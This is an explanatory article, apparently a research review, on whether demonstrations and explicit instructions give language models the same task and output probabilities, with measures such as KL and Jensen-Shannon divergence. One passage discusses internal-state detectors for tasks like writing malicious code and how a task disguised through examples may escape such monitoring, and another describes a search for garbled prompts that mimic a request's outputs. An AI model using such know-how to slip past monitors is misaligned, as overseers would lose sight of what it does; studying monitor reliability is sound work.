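# Do demonstrations act as implicit instructions? How examples and explicit instructions shape a language model's output probabilities

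## What does it mean to say that demonstrations act as an implicit instruction?

A language model is a program that continues a given text, called the prompt. A person can convey a task in the prompt by describing it, as in "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt", or by giving a few solved cases (Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago, France with Paris) followed by "Egypt". A capable model should answer "Cairo" either way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) open *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* with this pair of prompts and point out that they share only the final query.

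The sentence about capital cities is an instruction, and each solved case is a demonstration. The implicit-instruction hypothesis is the natural idea that demonstrations affect a model as an instruction naming the same task would. The phrase "as an instruction would" can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others.

### Prompts and probabilities

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities make up its output distribution. For an answer several tokens long, one multiplies. If c is the prompt and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

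P(y₁ … yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced GPT-2, lists some of these numbers. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, GPT-2 gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4%. When asked for the largest US state by land mass, it gave the wrong answer, "California", a probability of 59.2%. The probabilities reflect what the model predicts, whether or not the answer is true.

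The prediction depends on everything to the right of the bar. A new prompt changes only that part and leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged. Radford and colleagues observed that a general system should predict an output from both an input and a task, and that ordinary language can express all three in one string. Let x be the query "Egypt", D the three demonstrations and I the instruction. The question is then how P(y | D, x) compares with P(y | I, x) for the various answers y.

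In-context learning means adapting to a task from the prompt alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which popularized the term, used it for both instructions and demonstrations, but many later writers use it only for demonstrations.

The answer also depends on the model. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences. A base model might treat "Map a country to its capital city" as a line from a school worksheet and continue with another exercise. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, that GPT-2 without post-training coped poorly with the kind of instructions people write for human crowdworkers. Davidson and colleagues conclude from their experiments that base models can already learn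 from demonstrations, while following instructions depends on post-training. The hypothesis could therefore hold for a post-trained model and fail for the base model it came from.

### Four claims under one name

The hypothesis comes in at least four strengths:

1. *Equal accuracy.* Over a set of test inputs, the model gets as many right with the demonstrations as with the instruction.
2. *Equal output distributions.* For every input x and every answer y, P(y | D, x) equals P(y | I, x), or comes close by some chosen measure.
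3. *A task the model can state.* Having read the demonstrations, the model can write down, when asked, an instruction that describes the task correctly.
4. *A shared internal mechanism.* Both prompts lead to the answer through the same parts of the model.

It is easy to slide from one of these to the next, and none of the slides is safe.

Two prompts can have the same accuracy even when they produce very different probability distributions. For example, demonstrations might put 97% of the probability on "Cairo", while an instruction puts 55% there and most of the rest on "The", as the start of "The capital of Egypt is Cairo". If we score only the most probable token, both prompts are right, and their accuracy may be the same over two hundred countries. But answers sampled from the model would differ noticeably between the two prompts. Two prompts can also reach the same accuracy while failing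 on different countries.

A model can agree with the instructed model on the test inputs while following a different rule. Tokyo, Santiago, Paris and Cairo are all capitals, but each is also its country's largest city. A model that took the task to be "name the largest city" would give the same probabilities as the instructed model for Egypt, but not for Australia. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a transformation. Models had to apply the transformation to a new grid and state the rule. In one puzzle the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle, and OpenAI's o3 gave that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead gave the rule of finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the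 second smallest. Claude's rule fits every demonstration, and its output grid was correct.

Even if the distributions are equal for every country, it does not follow that the model can name the task. "Which task do these examples show?" is a different prompt from "Egypt", with its own distribution over continuations, and the definition of one distribution does not constrain the other. People are often in this position too. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites the old finding that humans implicitly learn rules they cannot then articulate, and notes that the same may be true of models.

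Doing a task well from demonstrations is poor evidence that a model can say what the task is. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) built 48 artificial concepts out of attributes that take the values low, medium and high. They showed four post-trained models 100 or 200 labelled examples of each concept, after checking that only one concept fit the examples. The models often labelled new cases accurately but described the concept badly, usually by adding irrelevant attributes. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A description counted as correct only if it agreed with the true concept across the whole input space, or a large fixed sample of it, while the prediction test used only 32 new cases per concept, and a slightly wrong concept can label all 32 correctly. The study also measured accuracy rather than full output distributions, so its result is closely related to the question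 of matching output probabilities but doesn't test it directly.

As for mechanism, a model might produce the same correct sentence about capital cities by two quite different internal routes. Davidson and colleagues come close to a concrete case. They obtained their instructions by showing demonstrations to a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, and asking it to write instructions for the task it inferred, so on these tasks a model could evidently put the demonstrations into words. Then they looked inside smaller models of the same family, at the attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The heads that mattered most for demonstrations were mostly not the ones that mattered most for instructions. (The model that wrote the instructions and the models they opened up were different ones, which is why this is only close to a case.)

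The inferences also fail in the other direction, so the stronger of the four claims don't imply the weaker ones. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on computers and with robots, each agent was asked about the rule before it acted. In 53–69% of cases the agent identified the rule correctly and then failed to carry it out. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that engage many of the same heads with different strength. Despite this shared machinery, accuracy differed by up to a factor of four among the prompts for a single task, finding the opposite of a word.

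### What one kind of prompt carries and the other leaves out

One reason to doubt that demonstrations and instructions are fully equivalent is that they contain different information. A post from the Stanford AI Lab lists what a set of demonstrations can convey: the kind of input to expect, the range of possible outputs, the format, and the mapping from input to output. Someone writing a short instruction usually thinks only of the mapping. Experiments by Min and colleagues, described in the post, show that the rest matters a good deal. They began with demonstrations whose labels they had drawn at random, which removed the mapping. When they then replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated news collection, accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points. Replacing the labels with random English words also lowered accuracy by up to 16 points.

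Demonstrations most clearly act as an implicit instruction when they show the format of the answer. Brown and colleagues give the example of the request "make a table of world records for the 200m dash". Even a human would have to guess which columns to include, but one finished table would show them. In the capitals example, the demonstrations show that the answer should be only a city name, which the instruction doesn't specify. Davidson and colleagues dropped a few classification datasets from their comparison because a minimal instruction would not have specified the form of the answer. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it removed tasks where the two kinds of prompt would be expected to differ most.

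Demonstrations also carry information that the prompt's writer didn't intend to include. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested five models on three datasets in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single demonstration, its label affected the results. In 11 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, the best results came from a demonstration in which the second sentence did follow from the first. An instruction that only lists the permitted labels doesn't single out one of them in this way.

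The main advantage of instructions over demonstrations is scope. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) notes that "Translate French to English" covers every possible French phrase, whereas a list of examples is finite and leaves the reader to extrapolate. An instruction can also contain exceptions. For example, it can specify which city to give for Bolivia, which has a constitutional capital, Sucre, and a seat of government, La Paz. No number of demonstrations about Japan and France would settle this. According to Lou and colleagues, the instructions that people write for crowdworkers often have a section on things to avoid, which are hard to demonstrate except by giving many examples without them. An instruction can also give the reason for a task, which helps with cases that its author did not foresee.

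Some sets of demonstrations specify a task more precisely than others. In an experiment in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), one task was to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. Some demonstrations fitted several plausible rules, while others fitted only one. On the same test questions, the unambiguous demonstrations gave higher accuracy, and the gap generally grew as the number of demonstrations rose. Adding more ambiguous examples is therefore a poor substitute for an instruction stating that the answer should be the founder.

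But explicit instructions can be ambiguous too. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, mention the Indian English request "please revert with the numbers", where "revert" means "reply". A model that has seen the word mainly in programming text will associate it with undoing a change. A few sample replies would make the intended task clear.

### How the idea arose

The idea that examples tell a model which task to do is about as old as the practice of giving them. Radford and colleagues put pairs of English and French sentences, joined by an equals sign, before the sentence they wanted GPT-2 to translate, to help it "infer that this is the desired task". The translations were bad. The same paper has an early example of something like an instruction. Adding "TL;DR:", an abbreviation that often precedes summaries online, after a news article made GPT-2 summarise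 it, and removing the cue lowered its score by 6.4 points.

The method worked with GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it "zero-shot", with only an instruction, "one-shot", with one demonstration added, and "few-shot", with typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. Brown and colleagues define the one-shot and few-shot settings as including the instruction, so these scores measure how much demonstrations add to an instruction, not whether they can replace one.

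"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from the examples or recognises tasks it met in training, and suggests that the answer may vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, since a handful of sentence pairs is too few to learn a language from, but it might learn to unscramble words from the examples in the prompt. The implicit-instruction hypothesis looks much more plausible for translation, because an instruction can only call on an ability the model already has or spell out how to proceed.

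Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples mostly help the model recognize a task it already knows, and may simply "instruct" it on what to do. Their evidence came from French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). Using Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, and a prompt format with only the labels "French:" and "English:", they got 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. A prompt describing a masterful French translator, also without examples, got 32.9.

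The match is striking, but it is a thin basis for a general claim because it concerns one language pair and two models. The GPT-3 paper had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be one of these two, but they could not repeat that test. Equal BLEU scores also do not mean equal translations, let alone equal probabilities. Moreover, a model can treat a demonstration as subject matter rather than as an instruction. In Reynolds and McDonell's own results, the score fell to 27.6 with exactly one example, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story and let its content leak into the translation.

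The idea of locating a task has nonetheless lasted, and later theorists expressed it mathematically by treating both demonstrations and instructions as evidence about a hidden task.

### One detector or two?

The question matters in practice for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. Suppose someone wants a detector that uses a model's internal state to detect when the model is working on a certain task, such as writing malicious code. The obvious way to build it is to give the model that task in several prompts and look for what the internal states have in common. If those prompts were all instructions, the detector might not work when a user conveys the same task through examples alone.

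A detector meant to recognise a task from either instructions or demonstrations needs the two to share an internal mechanism, or at least an internal trace. Equal accuracy doesn't help, and equal output distributions help only if the detector just monitors outputs. Asking the model which task it has inferred would work if its answers were reliable, but the results of Liu and colleagues are discouraging. The evidence for a shared mechanism or trace is divided. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and demonstrations mostly use different attention heads, and warn that it may be hard to monitor tasks across forms of presentation, including tasks that someone has deliberately disguised. Yang and colleagues looked instead for heads whose output, translated into vocabulary, gave words describing the task, and found that on average 73% of these heads were common to instructions and demonstrations.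 One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yielded "cities" both for a sentence about the capital of Japan and for a list that paired England with London and Korea with Seoul. Both groups studied this model, so their disagreement has a lot to do with which heads they counted. A detector that read the heads Yang and colleagues found would have a better chance of recognising the task in either form.

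## How can the effects of two prompts on output probabilities be compared?

Accuracy is easy to compare by scoring both sets of answers. Finding out whether demonstrations and an instruction produce the same output distribution requires reading the probabilities themselves and choosing a measure of how far apart they are. How the probabilities are read and which measure is chosen can make the same two prompts look close together or far apart.

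### The procedure

1. Fix the queries. Both prompts must end in the same test inputs x₁ to x_N, such as a list of countries, and none of these should appear among the demonstrations.
2. Build matched prompts. For each query, write one prompt with the demonstrations D and one with the instruction I. Keep everything else the same, especially the text just before the answer.
3. Read the answer probabilities. Append each candidate answer to each prompt and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.
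4. Renormalise over the answer set. If A is the set of candidate answers, divide each answer's probability by their total: q(y | c, x) = P(y | c, x) / Σ P(y′ | c, x), where c is the prompt and the sum runs over all y′ in A.
5. For each query, compute a distance between q(· | D, x) and q(· | I, x).
6. Average these distances over the queries.

The size of the difference between the two prompts' probabilities has to be measured on each query before averaging across queries. If the demonstrations make "yes" more probable than the other prompt does on half the queries, and less probable by the same amount on the other half, the two prompts' average probabilities will be equal even though their probabilities differ on every query.

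Renormalising requires a list of possible answers, which open-ended tasks don't have. For these tasks, Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, pooled the 20 leading candidate answers from all their runs and renormalised over the pool. Renormalising discards information whether it uses a fixed list or a pool. In the earlier example about Egypt, the two prompts differed mainly in how much probability went to "The" instead of "Cairo", so their distributions might be almost identical after renormalising over the names of capital cities. That is suitable for comparing which city the model favours, but it hides a difference in what the model will write. A careful study therefore reports how much probability fell outside the answer set under each prompt.

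### Three measures of distance

Let p and q be two distributions over the same answers. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q, the output distributions under the two prompts, give to any one set of answers. This makes it the easiest of the three measures to interpret.

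The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), compares the probability distributions p and q that a model assigns to answers under two prompts. It is the average, over answers drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under p to its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence has no upper limit, and swapping p and q generally changes it.

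The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats. With logarithms to base 2 the maximum is 1, so values from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same unit.

Here is an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The instruction gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the demonstrations give 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. Both prompts favour A, but the total variation distance is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.15. The KL divergence from demonstrations to instruction is

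0.70 ln(0.70/0.80) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.093 − 0.041 + 0.277 = 0.143 nats.

In the other direction it is 0.098 nats. The midpoint is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), and the Jensen-Shannon divergence comes to 0.028 nats.

The KL divergence depends heavily on answers that one prompt makes very improbable. Suppose the instruction gave C a probability of only 0.0005 and the rest of C's probability went to B. Total variation would rise from 0.15 to 0.20, while the KL divergence from demonstrations to instruction would rise from 0.143 to 1.04 nats. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied how hints about a user's background shift a model's film recommendations. The first piece of a film's title might be quite probable after one conversation and very improbable after another, so they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence,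 which stays finite and stable in such cases. They also used it to rank the model's layers by their influence on the output. When they switched to total variation or a symmetric form of KL, seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same. The choice of measure may therefore matter less than the example above suggests, at least for rankings.

Any of the three distances is more informative than the flip rate, the share of queries on which the top answer changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "yes" falling from 95% to 85%, which the flip rate misses because "yes" is still the top answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B, an open model, read short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral rewording did. Yet the swap to female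 lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, and the shift in the probabilities was clearly statistically significant, though small, with an excess of about 0.005 in Jensen-Shannon divergence. None of the three distances gives the direction of a shift, so one must also check which answers gained probability.

### The noise floor

A distance of 0.028 nats means little by itself, because two prompts of the same kind also differ. Replacing Japan, Chile and France with Kenya, Peru and Norway in the demonstrations will shift the probabilities for Egypt a little, and so will rewording the instruction. These distances within one kind of prompt form a noise floor, and the distance between demonstrations and an instruction is interesting only if it exceeds that floor.

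Wang and Xia measured a baseline for how much answer distributions differ between demonstration sets from the same task. For each of 200 queries, they randomly drew 50 pairs of these sets and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in nats, between the two answer distributions that each pair produced.

| Task | Demonstrations per set | Median divergence | 90th percentile | Pairs at or below 0.05 |
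|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 8 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 63% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 16 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 91% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 24 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 96% |
| Fact retrieval | 16 | 0.041 | 0.084 | 67% |
| Fact retrieval | 24 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 90% |
| Fact retrieval | 32 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 95% |

Suppose the 0.028 in the worked example came from the multiple-choice task. With eight demonstrations, it would be smaller than the typical gap between two sets of demonstrations, so there would be no reason to think the instruction did anything different. With 24 demonstrations, it would be at the 90th percentile of the floor. A study that uses only a handful of demonstrations can therefore make almost any instruction look equivalent to them. A low floor isn't a sign of quality because, as Wang and Xia point out, a model may give the same wrong answer whichever demonstrations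 it gets.

Rewording an instruction can also change the output probabilities, even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measures this variation by averaging the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all pairs of equivalent templates for the same example. Comparing prompts without such a baseline can mislead, as Yang, Levy and colleagues showed with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. They then revisited a published study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical triage by language models. When they used paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance.

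Their statistical test can also be used here. For each query, one subtracts the distance produced by a harmless change from the distance produced by the change of interest, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. To compare demonstrations with instructions, one would run the test twice, subtracting the distance between two demonstration sets the first time and the distance between two wordings of the instruction the second, since one of these distances may be much larger than the other.

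The scatter in outputs from repeated runs of the same prompt can be large, but it is still too low a floor for comparing two prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 11% and 34% of the variance in its measures of creative output to variation within a single model. In the triage study, however, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the scatter from repeated sampling, and 12 of those 14 disappeared when Yang, Levy and colleagues compared them with paraphrases.

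Finding that two prompts' output probabilities differ no more than those of paraphrases of the same prompt does not prove that the two prompts are equivalent. The sample may be too small to detect a difference, or the paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, which would increase the distance between them. To claim equivalence, researchers should state in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the actual difference is smaller.

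### Distances over whole texts

Many tasks have no short list of answers. If the request is to describe how stars form, the outputs are whole paragraphs, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible paragraphs. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, estimate the KL divergence between two prompts by sampling. They draw n texts d₁ to dₙ from the model under the original prompt p\*, compute the probability of each text under both prompts, and average the log ratio:

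KL(p\* ‖ p) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ln P(dᵢ | p\*) − ln P(dᵢ | p)].

They used this distance to search for prompts that would imitate other prompts. They took 100 texts that the open chat model Vicuna-7B had written in response to an ordinary request, and looked for a new prompt that made those texts as probable as possible. The search changed one token at a time, without regard to readability. For comparison, they showed the same texts to GPT-4 and asked what prompt could have produced them.

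One original request was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which was 19.4 nats away from the original. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which was 3.7 nats away. In the five examples that Melamed and colleagues print, the garbled prompts lie between 1.6 and 4.4 nats from the originals and GPT-4's fluent guesses between 12.9 and 19.4. Over 100 requests, the search came closer than GPT-4 in 92% of cases when it started from GPT-4's guess. The comparison slightly favoured the search, because it minimised exactly this distance and GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's guesses also weren't strict paraphrases. Its question about soil, for example, left out the request for two ways.

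Prompts that look nothing alike can induce similar output distributions, so a list of countries and cities could act like a sentence about capitals, as the implicit-instruction hypothesis suggests. But similar distributions are weak evidence that the model interprets the demonstrations as that sentence, since a nonsense string can induce a similar distribution too. Sensible rewordings of an instruction can also produce very different distributions over whole texts, so the difference may be large even between prompts with the same meaning.

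"Similar" is also relative here. A KL divergence of 4 nats means that a typical text is about 55 times as probable under the prompt that produced it as under the other, so one text would often be enough to tell the two prompts apart. At 14 nats the factor is about 1.2 million. Melamed and colleagues note that KL limits total variation through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). But total variation can't exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information above 2 nats, where four of their five printed examples fall. The KL values are this large partly because the KL divergence of a text is a sum over its tokens. Spread over 200 tokens, 4 nats is only 0.02 nats per token.

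The sampled estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisy and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is. To address this, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace the log ratio for each sampled token with the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at that position. The new estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than the original estimate's. They compare two models, but the calculation is the same for one model with two prompts.

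Adding up ordinary per-token Jensen-Shannon divergences doesn't give the divergence between two distributions over whole texts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that after an opening that is much more probable under one prompt, the midpoint between the whole-text distributions leans towards that prompt's next-token distribution instead of staying halfway between the two. The sum is therefore a different quantity, and it may exceed the Jensen-Shannon maximum of ln 2. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025), which compares instruction-only prompts with prompts that add examples in a classification task, instead averages the model's distributions over all output tokens and computes a single divergence. This is workable for short labels, but in longer texts averaging discards word order.

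### Confounds and controls

Even a distance well above the floor could come from a difference in length alone, rather than from the task that the two prompts convey. An instruction may have ten words, while twenty demonstrations may have several hundred. When Yang, Levy and colleagues had a model paraphrase between 5% and 60% of the tokens in medical prompts, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% at the lightest paraphrase to 14% at the heaviest. They therefore have each baseline paraphrase change as many tokens as the main change does. This can't be done properly here, because replacing an instruction with demonstrations changes nearly every token before the query. One can instead pad the instruction with irrelevant sentences, or vary the number of demonstrations and see whether the distance changes with length.

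The answer format is harder to control because demonstrations show it implicitly. Adding "Answer with the name of the city only" to both prompts removes most of the difference, but it also removes part of what demonstrations contribute. The best solution is to compare the prompts both with and without this sentence. The drop in distance between the output distributions when it is added shows how much of the original gap was due to format alone.

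A related problem is that one answer can have several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) observes that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even when they mean the same thing, and only one of them may be on the list of answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the probability lost to this competition as the probability of all synonyms of the listed answers minus the probability of the listed answers. It adds that if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, the competition cannot change the top answer.

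Probability on synonyms outside the list can still change the distance. In the worked example, if the instruction left 10% of the raw probability outside the list, all of it on synonyms of B, its true distribution would be (0.72, 0.235, 0.045) instead of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.085, more than half the distance of 0.15 between the prompts. The obvious control is to add the probabilities of each answer's synonyms to its own before comparing the prompts. Holtzman and colleagues instead reweight each answer by how probable it is in that kind of task before the model has seen the particular question.

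Some researchers save effort by reading only the first token of each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that "very positive" and "very negative" then become indistinguishable. Two prompts could lead the model to opposite verdicts on a film review and still have a distance of zero. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens avoids this but tends to favour short labels. A common correction takes the geometric mean per token, but this favours labels with predictable endings, such as "Business & Finance". These corrections are meant to improve classification. To compare output distributions, we should use the plain product, because it is the probability that the model will produce the label.

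Models also favour some labels regardless of the input. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list three such biases from earlier work: towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels that come last in it, and words that were common in training. Demonstrations are especially likely to trigger the first two because they contain a sequence of labels. Since the order of the examples also affects the output, experimenters should shuffle them and average over several orders. Each label should appear equally often where possible.

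Calibration can reduce the remaining bias towards particular answers. One method is to run each prompt with an empty input, such as "N/A", divide the answer probabilities for the real input by those for the empty input, and renormalise. But an empty input may not be neutral. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), when the task is to judge whether a sentence follows from a question, putting "N/A" in both places pushes the model towards "entailment", probably because the two texts match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the task's own texts, but *Batch Calibration* reports that this failed on the same kind of task. Even when calibration works, it is not always appropriate. If demonstrations make a model favour the label of the last demonstration, that bias is part of their effect on the output probabilities, and users will experience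 it. Uncalibrated distances are therefore more relevant when the question is whether two prompts have the same effect, while calibrated distances are more relevant to whether the model inferred the same task from both.

It also helps to check which answers or tokens produce the distance. In the worked example, C contributes 85% of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence can be just as concentrated over a full vocabulary. In the high-divergence cases that Yan and colleagues inspected, 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of at least 33,000 accounted for more than 90% of it. Those tokens were the beginnings of film titles, as the researchers had hoped. If they had been "The" and "Sure", the large divergence would have reflected only how the model opens its reply.

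Finally, many companies don't release their models' probabilities. With short answers, one can estimate them by sampling repeatedly and counting, but sampling error inflates the distance. In the worked example, two batches of 100 answers, both sampled with the instruction, would differ by about 0.055 in total variation on average, although the true distance is zero. For longer outputs, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, sample the same number of replies to each prompt and score how similar every pair is in meaning. They then compare the scores for pairs of replies to one prompt with the scores for pairs that include a reply to each prompt. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies between the prompts many times and recompute it. Even if the test finds no difference in meaning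 by that similarity score, the distributions may still differ.

### Small distances and internal mechanisms

A study could control for all this and find that the output probabilities from demonstrations and an instruction are at least as close as those from two wordings of the instruction. It would still be unclear whether the model reached its answers in the same way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions while their internal representations remain very different. In the proof, the models' probabilities converge as both become more certain of the same answers, but their internal vectors don't change, and no linear transformation turns one model's vectors into the other's.

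Their theorem concerns two models, but here one model receives two prompts, so matching outputs are somewhat stronger evidence of similar internal vectors. In the class of models they study, a token's probability depends on how well the model's final internal vector lines up with a fixed vector for that token, and both prompts use the same token vectors. If the two output distributions were exactly equal over the whole vocabulary, the final vectors would also have to be equal, provided the token vectors point in enough different directions. But when the model is almost certain of its answer, nearly equal distributions don't guarantee nearly equal final vectors. Once we renormalise over three answers, even exact equality fixes only two numbers, while the vector may have thousands. The earlier layers, where the attention heads that Davidson and colleagues compared have much of their effect,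 could differ even if the final vectors were equal.

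## What should a model that infers its task do with demonstrations and with instructions?

A set of demonstrations and an instruction may give output probabilities that differ by more than the noise floor. Whether this counts against the implicit-instruction hypothesis depends on how much the probabilities should differ in a model that uses both prompts as clues to the same task. The most developed theory of this treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference and predicts when the two prompts should give the same probabilities and when they shouldn't.

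### Averaging over possible tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the documents a model trains on. A Wikipedia biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Knowing that a page is a biography helps the model predict the next word, but the page isn't labeled as one, so the model has to infer this from the preceding words. The same skill helps with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents don't look like this, but the examples share a hidden "concept", the link from names to nationalities, and a model that infers it will answer "Polish".

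If we call the concept a task t and simplify a little, the probability of answer y to query x after a prompt c is

P(y | c, x) = Σ P(y | x, t) P(t | c, x),

where the sum runs over all possible tasks. The first factor is the answer distribution the model would have if the task were certain. The second is the task's posterior, its probability once the prompt has been counted as evidence. The model never has to choose a task. It averages over all of them, and as the evidence mounts one task comes to dominate the average.

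Xie and colleagues proved that this works for an artificial kind of training text, in which a hidden state changes at random from token to token and each concept has its own probabilities for those changes. They assumed that the model matches its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs there. They also needed each example to count against every rival concept by more than a certain margin, because a prompt made of unrelated examples is itself an improbable document. Under these conditions, the model's most probable answer converges to the correct one as examples are added. Longer examples help as well, since the inputs carry evidence about the concept and not only the labels. (This fits the finding that wrong labels often do less harm than one would expect.)

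The theorem is narrower than its reputation suggests. It concerns the most probable answer, so it is more relevant to equal accuracy than to equal output distributions, and its prompts contain no instructions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper, also points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### One term for the instruction, one for each demonstration

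Tong and colleagues put the instruction into the model. They assume that once the task is fixed, the instruction I, the demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) and the query x are independent of one another. The probability of the whole prompt under task t is then a product:

P(I | t) × P(x | t) × P(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × P(x_N, y_N | t).

Multiplying this by the task's prior, π(t), gives its posterior up to a constant. To compare task A with task B, we divide one posterior by the other, which removes the constant, and take logarithms:

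ln [P(A | I, D, x) / P(B | I, D, x)] = ln [π(A)/π(B)] + ln [P(I | A)/P(I | B)] + Σ ln [P(xᵢ, yᵢ | A)/P(xᵢ, yᵢ | B)].

The instruction adds one term to the log-odds, and each demonstration adds another. The query would also add a term, which is zero if the query is equally likely under both tasks. The instruction's term has no special status in the formula. One can also include it in the prior, as *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) does to measure how many demonstrations a description is worth.

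Suppose task A is "name the largest city" and task B is "name the capital", with equal priors. An instruction to name capitals favours B by 20 to 1. Each demonstration, such as Australia paired with Sydney, favours A by only 3 to 1, perhaps because lists of capitals often contain this mistake. After n demonstrations, the odds on A are 3ⁿ to 20.

| Demonstrations | Odds on A with the instruction | Probability of A with the instruction | Probability of A without it |
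|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 : 20 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 9 : 20 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 27 : 20 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 81 : 20 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

If the query is Canada, the third demonstration changes the model's top answer from Ottawa to Toronto. The flip rate would therefore reflect only the third demonstration, although all three moved the log-odds by the same amount, ln 3 (about 1.1).

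### When the two prompts should match

Now take two separate prompts that both aim at the capital. One has only the instruction, and the other has only demonstrations, each favouring the capital by 3 to 1. With two possible tasks, the total variation distance between the output distributions is

|P(A | D, x) − P(A | I, x)| × TV(P(· | x, A), P(· | x, B)).

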